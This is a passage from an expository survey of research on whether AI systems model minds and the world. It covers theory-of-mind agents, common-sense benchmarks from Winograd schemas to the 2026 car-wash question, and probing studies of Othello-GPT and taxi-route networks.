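The agents were programs that moved around small grids with walls and coloured objects. After training to predict the behaviour of many such agents, ToMnet could make predictions about an unfamiliar one from a few episodes. It had no built-in assumption that agents were rational, and some were far from rational. Among agents that could see but had no memory, ToMnet separated those that followed walls clockwise from those that followed them anticlockwise, a difference the researchers had not known about.

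To test false beliefs, the researchers used agents that had to reach a star before collecting their favourite object. When an agent stepped on the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it missed any swap that happened farther away. In a grid version of the Sally–Anne test, each agent passed its favourite object on the way to the star. The agent was much less likely to turn back towards the object's old location if the object had moved within view, but it turned back as usual if the object had moved out of view.

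ToMnet was given the whole grid, but it correctly predicted that agents would act on their outdated information. Its predictions followed much the same pattern when its training had included no swaps, so it had not simply memorized how agents respond to them. However, it did not learn a sharp limit to what an agent could see, and it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. It might have learned only that agents react to nearby changes and otherwise continue as before, which would be enough to pass this test without representing beliefs.

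Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict where an agent would report that each object was. The training required agents that reported their beliefs at every step, which people do not do. A paper on a later variant, ToMnet-N, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), concludes that the variant's performance came mainly from recognizing patterns rather than inferring mental states.

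### Hypotheses from a language model

Inverse planning needs someone to list the possible goals and beliefs in advance, and ToMnet needs thousands of examples from a similar world. Language models can suggest what a person in an unfamiliar story might be thinking, but on their own they make mistakes about who knows what. Since 2024, several systems have therefore used a language model to propose hypotheses and a Bayesian or similar procedure to weigh them.

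Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built one for games with several players. The language model writes down guesses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and predicts that player's next move from each guess. Each guess has a score V, which changes after every prediction:

V ← V + 0.3 (r − V)

Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The system relies on a guess once its score reaches 0.7. A score that starts at 0 passes 0.7 after four correct predictions in a row, and one wrong prediction then lowers it to about 0.23. The system beat other language-model agents in most scenarios in each of four games. It also beat agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of the games, although some of those agents had trained for about a billion steps.

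*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes thought tracing, a method that follows one character through a story. A language model infers what the character perceives at each step and maintains four hypotheses about what the character is thinking. It then rates how likely the character's next action would be under each hypothesis, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program turns these ratings into weights, drops hypotheses with low weights and copies those with high weights. The ratings could in principle allow for habit and forgetfulness, because they don't depend on a planner that calculates what a rational person would do.

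With this method, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 59.5% to 76% on reworded stories of the Sally–Anne type. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 67%. The method's gain came entirely from stories in which the character had a false belief, where accuracy rose from 38.5% to 84.5%. When the character's belief was true, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.5%, so the method also made GPT-4o more likely to attribute false beliefs to characters who had none. The method also lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 on questions about a person searching a home, from 47% to 44%.

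AutoToM stays closer to inverse planning. Its language model proposes a few values for each unknown and estimates the separate probabilities, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal. Ordinary arithmetic then combines them by Bayes' rule. AutoToM also chooses which unknowns to include, by looking for a model with a high score:

U = −H − α · (number of unknowns)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, and α is a small penalty for complexity. In one story, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague secretly replaces it with almond milk. AutoToM's first model gave even odds on which milk the barista believed was in the jug, an entropy of 1 bit. After AutoToM enlarged the model, the probability that the barista believed it was oat milk rose to 90%, and the entropy fell to 0.47 bits. The score does not measure accuracy, so a model that is confidently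 wrong can also pass.

Across five sets of questions, AutoToM averaged 82.4%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used. The best reasoning model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaged 74.2%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the figures do not show how much the method would add to a stronger model. On the food-truck scenarios, AutoToM's estimates of the student's beliefs correlated with people's judgements at 0.73, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o's own estimates.

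Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better inferences made a helper more useful. In a simulated home, the helper had to watch someone start a chore, such as setting the table, then infer the goal and help. Using AutoToM's inferences, the helper sped up the chores by 27.7% on average. Using GPT-4o's, the speedup was 6.8%, hardly better than the 6.3% from picking goals at random.

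## From 2011: tests of common sense, from pronoun puzzles to the car wash question

AutoToM's designers could test it by timing chores in a simulated home. Most tests of common sense are written questions, which cost less to run and are easier to mark, but a system can sometimes answer them correctly without any common sense. Since 2011, researchers have repeatedly designed questions to prevent this. Language models now pass many of these tests, and people still disagree about what passing them shows.

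### Pronoun puzzles

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy if the last word is "large" and the suitcase if the last word is "small". The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader apparently has to know how objects fit into containers. The name comes from Terry Winograd, the author of SHRDLU, who used a similar pair of sentences in 1972.

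Pairing the sentences defeats many heuristics. A program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would get one sentence right and its twin wrong. If examiners picked one sentence from each pair at random, the program would score about 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going fast. Few sentences meet all these rules. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, could produce about three pairs an hour. The set researchers usually report results on has only 273 sentences.

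*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, describes the only contest, held in 2016. To win $25,000, a system had to score at least 90% in two rounds and come within five points of human performance. Schemas were scarce, so the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from published text. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". People had scored above 90% on these problems. The best of the six systems scored 58%, after the organisers corrected faulty punctuation in its input, and the worst scored 32%. No system qualified for the second round, so the organisers did not hold it.

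Language models solved the puzzles within three years. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his co-authors got 72.5% of the 273 sentences right by giving a language model extra training on similar problems. By November another team had reached 90.1%.

A 2022 paper by Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and others concludes that the test met two of its three aims. It was easy for people to take and for examiners to mark, but it did not measure common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to as well. They now think a model could learn to use the fact that large things don't fit into small ones to resolve pronouns, but still be unable to use it when packing a suitcase. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence.

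Some of the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Other researchers found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs more often than trees. But a program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so associations this simple can't explain a score of 90%. The paper's better evidence comes from experiments by Elazar and others in 2021, in which scores dropped significantly after the researchers changed the training and made the marking stricter.

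If critics can withdraw a test whenever a machine passes it, no result will count against them. Kocijan and colleagues partly avoid this by proposing harder tests in advance, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They accept that these tests would be much harder to mark.

### Filtering out the shortcuts

Other researchers kept the multiple-choice format and tried to remove the shortcuts. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid online workers to write tens of thousands of sentence pairs and had other workers check them. An algorithm then looked for patterns that no person had noticed:

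1. A language model turns each question into a vector.
2. Sixty-four simple classifiers each learn to predict the answers from the vectors of 10,000 randomly chosen questions, then guess the answers to the rest.
3. The algorithm deletes the questions that the classifiers most often got right, up to 500 at a time, if they were right at least 75% of the time.
4. It repeats this until there are fewer than 500 such questions to delete.

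One of the deleted questions was about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a model could choose the balls by matching the tone of the words, without knowing anything about monkeys.

About 12,300 questions remained after filtering. People answered 94.0% correctly, and the best models of 2019 scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many examples they had trained on. Kocijan and colleagues reported that the top score had reached 91.2% by 2022, but they also found many of the questions flawed. The filter sometimes deleted only one sentence of a pair, which left about a third of the questions unpaired and undid part of Levesque's design.

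*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) examined why BERT did well on SWAG, a common-sense test from 2018. SWAG described a situation, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and asked which of four endings was most likely. People scored 88%, and BERT soon scored over 86%. When the researchers trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%, while guessing would have given 25%. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognise that model's style.

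For HellaSwag, they used a better model to write the wrong endings and kept replacing the ones that BERT could spot. People then removed any that were too plausible. One remaining wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6% on the finished test, and the larger version of BERT scored 47.3%. This lead did not last either. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) lists HellaSwag among older tests of common sense and reports that the best models are now close to human level on most of them.

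Filtering removes only the shortcuts that the filtering model can detect. A stronger model that later passes the test may have learned how the world works or may rely on subtler shortcuts.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking.

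In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models that month and asked each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive" on the first try. When he asked each model ten times, only five were right every time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Thirty-three were wrong every time, and the other 15 gave mixed answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

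The usual reasoning in the wrong answers was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Some right answers were also badly reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on its first try, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the person should walk.

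When a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, 71.5% chose "drive", a lower rate than seven of the models achieved. Eight of the nine Claude models in Wunderlich's test answered "walk" every time. Yet in November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem".

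### Taking away the reason to drive

A model may answer "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it defaults to driving as the safe answer to this kind of question. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by also asking questions without the hidden constraint. For example, someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

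They began with seven models that they could run on their own computers, which gave them the exact probability of each answer. For every question they calculated a score:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The test placed the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same with a coffee shop, which people walk to if it is near and drive to if it is far. If the need to bring the car determined the model's answer, the score for the car wash would be negative and the same at every distance.

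Instead, each model's score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as its score for the coffee shop. The two curves had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The constraint lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, but distance still mattered. Two models show what this means at 10 metres:

| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash | Difference | Answer for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
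| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −3.5 | Walk |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 | Drive |

Qwen3-32B favoured walking by about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 134 to 1 for the car wash. The constraint greatly weakened its preference for walking but did not reverse it, and the model switched to driving only when the car wash was 2 kilometres away. The constraint had a slightly smaller effect on GPT-OSS-120B, which answered correctly only because its initial preference for walking was weak. It was the only one of the seven models to choose driving at every distance.

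The similar shapes do not prove that a model has misunderstood the question. A sensible person might also be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres, since the longer distance adds a second reason to drive. The stronger evidence against the other six models is that their answer changed with distance. The method also made the models answer without writing out any reasoning, so it measured only their immediate answers.

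Li and colleagues next asked 14 models a wider range of questions, in a set called HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark). In 142 of its 500 questions, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting choice. The models answered 84.2% of these correctly on average, but only 61.5% of those in which something had to be present at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. In 19 scenarios that came in several versions, accuracy fell from 84.3% when the wrong choice was less tempting, for example because the car wash was 2 miles away, to 70.0% when it was more tempting. GPT-OSS-120B, which had passed the distance test, came last overall with 70.6%.

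HOB also has versions without the constraint, but they differ from the originals in too many words for a fair comparison. The researchers therefore built CORE-100, which has 100 pairs of questions, with a very small edit separating the two questions in each pair. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough for a person to carry. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action for each question, and that action had to change between the two. Ten models then answered every question seven times in July 2026.

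The measure is selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that action when the edit has removed the constraint. A model that always chooses driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity S is 0, although it would get a perfect score on an ordinary test. For GPT-5.4, S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

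| | p_A | p_R | S | p_A when something must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model with higher selectivity than the human raters. Its lead is too small to mean much, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to choose the questions.

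All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed constraints that were present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but 18% of its answers to the versions without one assumed a constraint anyway. This may be partly because those versions were less natural, which could lead a model to respond as if each were a trick question. Raters scored their naturalness at 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, compared with about 4 for the versions with a constraint.

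Li and colleagues conclude that the leading models have not solved the car wash problem. That is true of GPT-5.4, which chose correctly only 47% of the time on questions where something had to be present. But four of the ten models were right at least 96% of the time on those questions, and companies have released stronger models since July.

The researchers also found that an AI grader could make the same mistake as the models. When they told GPT-5.4 about the constraint and asked it to grade answers to the versions of the questions without one, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded every answer correctly.

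### Questions that researchers chose because models fail them

Models did worse on two other tests from 2026, partly because of how researchers chose the questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil. They involve, for example, carrying water in a slotted spoon, fuelling an electric car at a petrol station and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The researchers hid the problem in each request among numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. A model passes only if it identifies the problem and does not give a plan or result that ignores it.

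Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, did best of 12 models, passing on 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5, from the same month, passed on 45.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7 on 8.8%. Models passed less often when a request contained more numbers. Some models often noticed the problem but went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its answers, and noticed the problem and declined in 27.1%.

These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers tried each request on a strong model while building the set, kept those it failed, and rewrote those it passed to hide the problem better. SaliTrap also has no matching requests that are possible, so a model that found fault with everything could do well. Telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible greatly raised its score, but this could be because the model found fault more often. In Li and colleagues'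 experiments, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score on HOB by nine points, but slightly lowered its selectivity on CORE-100.

Tang's BrainBench, from March 2026, has 100 questions in 20 categories. In one question, someone whose internet is down asks whether to google the problem or phone the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason did best of eight models, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions like the car wash one, such as whether to walk or sail to the dock when a boat needs repair there. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not formally test people on them. All eight models failed the same three questions on every attempt, and without human answers it is hard to know whether the models or the questions were at fault.

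### Why a model might say "walk"

One explanation is that the models may lack the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. The evidence is mostly against this. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the car wash 100 metres away, and it never recommended driving. But when Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the person walked, it corrected its answer 95% of the time. The follow-up was a leading question, but it did not supply the answer.

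Wu and colleagues checked for missing knowledge by going back to cases in which four models had shown some awareness of a problem but complied with the misleading request anyway. When asked about the relevant fact on its own, the models answered correctly over 90% of the time. The check left out cases in which the models had shown no awareness of the problem, which made up a large share of the failures, so missing knowledge may still explain those.

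Another explanation is that the question is ambiguous. More than a quarter of the 10,000 people chose "walk". Some of them were probably careless, but others may have reasoned that nobody would ask such a question if the car had to come along. The scenario may even have been too unclear for CORE-100, since one of the 15 candidates that failed the checks after a rewrite has the same label as HOB's car wash scenario. However, that candidate could have failed because of the version without the constraint.

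Ambiguity does not explain most of the models' answers, though. The reasons they gave Wunderlich were about the short distance, fuel and the environment, not the possibility that the car was already at the car wash or that the person had another errand there. The CORE-100 questions had also passed human checks, yet when someone needed to go across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

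The remaining explanation is that the models have the knowledge but do not use it. Jo's main experiment supports this. When he gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the facts it needed, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home, it correctly recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials. When he gave it no new facts but had it describe the situation and the task before recommending an action, it was right in 17 of 20. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

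The order of writing seems to matter because a language model's earlier words influence its later ones. In a second paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tried the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. When he put them inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview coach, which also told the model to lead with specifics, accuracy fell to between 0% and 30%. One answer began with "Short answer: Walk", then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

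Jo did not test a version of the question in which walking was the right answer, so his instructions may have made the model more likely to recommend driving whether or not it was right. Li and colleagues gave four models a similar instruction, to break the goal into steps before answering. It raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04 and did not clearly help the other three, including GPT-5.4, which had plenty of room to improve. Stating the task first may therefore work well for one question and one model but not in general.

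Unused knowledge is still the best of the three explanations for the car wash failures, but it does not excuse them. Brachman and Levesque define common sense as the effective use of what one already knows, so a model that has the knowledge that a car must be present to be washed but still recommends walking lacks common sense in that instance. The explanation is also partial, because the experiments recorded only the models' answers. They cannot show whether a network that answers "walk" represented the car's location but gave it too little weight, or did not represent it at all.

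## From 2021: whether language models hold a model of the world inside

Since 2021, researchers have examined the internal activity of networks, and not just their answers, to find out what the networks represent. They have mostly done this in small worlds with exact rules, such as board games, where they know what a correct model would contain. In one early study, Shubham Toshniwal and others trained a network on lists of chess moves and found that it nearly always predicted legal ones. They concluded that it was keeping track of the board, but did not check its internal activity for a representation of the board.

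### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact out of those activations. For example, they could run a model on thousands of short stories in which a glass in a kitchen either breaks or survives, record the activations, train a probe to tell the two kinds of story apart, and test it on new stories.

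A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word or use it. The probe may also calculate the answer itself. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell points out that if a network's activations were merely a compressed list of the moves in a game, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and calculate the board from the list. Researchers can guard against this by preferring linear probes, which are too simple to do such a calculation, and by checking how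 well the same probe does on an untrained network.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researchers change the activations until the probe reads "broken" instead of "whole", then let the network continue the story. If the woman then fetches a broom, the change affected the output as the hypothesis predicts. This doesn't show how the network determined that the glass had broken, or whether it would use the fact in a different kind of story. Later studies of how language models track characters' beliefs use the same method.

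### A network that saw only lists of moves

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so working out which moves are legal requires knowing the discs' current colours as well as which squares are occupied.

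Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated legal games of Othello. Its input was only the names of squares, such as "E3", in the order of play, with nothing to indicate that there was a board or that discs had colours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It had not simply memorised the games, since the error rate on test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, a quarter of all possible games.

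They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% they had on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

The intervention tested whether Othello-GPT used this board:

1. Give the network part of a game and use the probe to read the board.
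2. Choose one square to change, for example E6 from white to black.
3. Adjust the activations *x* in small steps until the probe reports the new board. Each step is x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's error relative to the new board and α sets the size of the step.
4. Do the same in every later layer, because the network otherwise partly restores the old board from activations that have not changed.
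5. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on the new board.

For a new board with eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's eight most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing. The intervention reduced the average number of these errors from 2.68, when the network was still predicting moves for the old board, to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the new board could never arise in a legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned what to do on those boards from any game in its training data.

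### "Mine" and "yours"

Mitchell was not impressed at first, because only the more powerful probes had worked. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong categories. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

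The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and 0 if it is "yours", and let *t* be 1 if Black is making the current move and 0 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe given only these two numbers would need weights *u*, *v* and *b* such that um + vt + b is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require b > 0 and u + v + b > 0, which add up to u + v + 2b > 0. The two white cases require u + b < 0 and v + b < 0, which add up to u + v + 2b < 0. No weights can satisfy both, but a linear probe can easily distinguish "mine" from "yours" by reading *m* alone.

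The simpler encoding also allowed a simpler intervention. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own on the model's internal board by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as Li's method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and failed.

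However, the network's internal board does not fully explain how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT increasingly often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board correctly. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the internal board in late positions, the predictions still changed as expected, with 0.11 errors on average. The network probably uses both the internal board and some shortcuts.

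### Larger models, and places and dates

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When predicting two moves in a row, they had error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models first trained on ordinary text usually did no better than models that were not, and often did worse.

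Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear formula to convert one model's activations into another's. After conversion, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. They regard their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn what lies outside it. But this test compared the models with each other, not with the board. The models had trained on only 20,000 games and still predicted illegal moves 15% to 38% of the time. They may have resembled each other because they had learned the same incomplete rules.

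In "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places, people and works, and trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of each place and the date of each person or work from the models' activations. The probes gave roughly correct answers for names they had not been trained on. This extends the evidence from models trained on board games to models trained on human writing. However, nearby towns tend to appear in the same texts, so the activations would reflect some geography even if the model never used it. Reading a city's latitude from the activations does not show that the model uses it when someone asks which of two cities is farther north.

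### A board made of many small rules

"OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics", a 2024 blog post by a group of student researchers, examines how Othello-GPT works out the state of its board. As Mitchell recounts, the students found many separate rules, each covering a few squares, and no single procedure for updating the board after each move. One artificial neuron, for example, responds when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This is right if the new disc has trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, but it can be wrong if the new disc has trapped something along a diagonal. Another neuron marks B4 as empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves. The rules sometimes contradict each other, but so many of them contribute to each square that the combined result is nearly always right.

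This finding is compatible with the interventions, which show that the network uses an internal board to choose moves. The students' work concerns how the network fills in that board. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of planets well by adding circles to circles. She doubts that the network's rules amount to the kind of model people have, because they are specific to this board and would not carry over to Othello on a 10-by-10 board.

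### Two routes to the same corner

Another test for a world model is whether a network's predictions all fit a single world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example of why legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and the only rule is that nobody may choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will choose legally in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

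Their main test relies on the definition of a state: if two sequences of moves lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations must be possible after both. Suppose two taxis going to the same address reach the same corner, one by driving north and then east, the other by driving east and then north. Any route that is now legal for one is legal for the other. A network that accepts "west, south, south" after the first sequence but rejects it after the second is not treating the taxis as being in the same place.

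A companion test compares taxis at two different corners. Some sequences of turns are legal from one corner but not the other, and the researchers measured how many of these the network distinguished correctly. Both tests use sequences rather than single turns because two corners may allow the same next turn and differ only several streets later.

The researchers built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route listed the origin, the destination, and then directions such as "north" or "east". One network trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. All three gave a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The network trained on the shortest routes found the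 true shortest route for 97% of trips it had not seen. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases.

By the new tests, these networks did much worse. The researchers also introduced detours, by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and leaving it to find another way. The last four columns of the table give the share of trips with a valid route when each turn had the stated chance of being replaced:

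| Training routes | Score on same corner | Score on different corners | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The same-corner test is strict. A network gives every turn some probability, so the researchers had to choose a threshold, and they counted a turn as accepted if its probability was above 1%. They sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single mismatch meant failure. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other would count as a mismatch, although the difference hardly affects what the network does. The detours are more convincing because they do not depend on a threshold, and because a driver with a map of Manhattan could still find the way after one wrong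 turn.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps that the networks' directions implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real street fit the directions. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets that ran over other streets, and streets labelled "northwest" that headed east. Simple slips would not explain this, because when the researchers corrupted correct directions at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. That rate was 20%, far higher than in the table, because the trips for the maps ran between random pairs of intersections instead of typical taxi destinations.

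These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that reliably achieve a wide range of goals. The two networks trained on shortest routes were not such agents, because they could not reach their destinations after a few detours.

Othello-GPT passed the same tests when trained on random games. It scored 98% on recognising that two openings lead to the same board, and at least 97% of its games remained legal when the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of its moves with random legal ones. A version trained on about 140,000 championship games scored 0% on the first test, and only 5% of its games remained legal when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves. Vafa suggests in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random games show a network the full range of possible moves, including bad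 ones that champions would never play. The two versions were also trained on very different numbers of games, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness.

The first version's success weakens the argument that a network made of local rules must be incoherent. A large enough collection of rules can behave like a single consistent board, at least on the board the network learned them for.

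Vafa and colleagues also tested eight existing language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. The researchers also compared sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. A model passed a case only if it judged all five further clues the same way after either set. GPT-4 passed in only 21% of cases, and Qwen 1.5 110B, the best of the eight, passed in 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the results show that a model can solve every complete puzzle without keeping consistent track of incomplete ones.

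### What a network learns from a few examples

A person who understands Othello can quickly learn a new task that depends on the board, such as saying who has more discs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea, which they call the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour one generalisation when the examples allow several. The test repeatedly gives a network a small new task and examines how the network generalises. Despite its name, it does not read the network's activations.

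In the simplest version, the researchers assign each state of the world a label of 0 or 1 at random. They train the network on 100 examples, each a sequence of moves with the label of the state it leads to. The network then predicts labels for new sequences, and the researchers repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. They calculate two measures:

- R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is the probability that the network gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state.
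- D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is 1 minus the probability that it gives the same label to two sequences that lead to different states.

Consider a counter that starts at position 1 on a line. R moves it one place right and L moves it one place left. The sequences "R" and "RRL" both lead to position 2, and "RR" leads to position 3. Suppose a network makes these predictions after training on four sets of labels:

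| True label of position 2 | True label of position 3 | Prediction for R | Prediction for RRL | Prediction for RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

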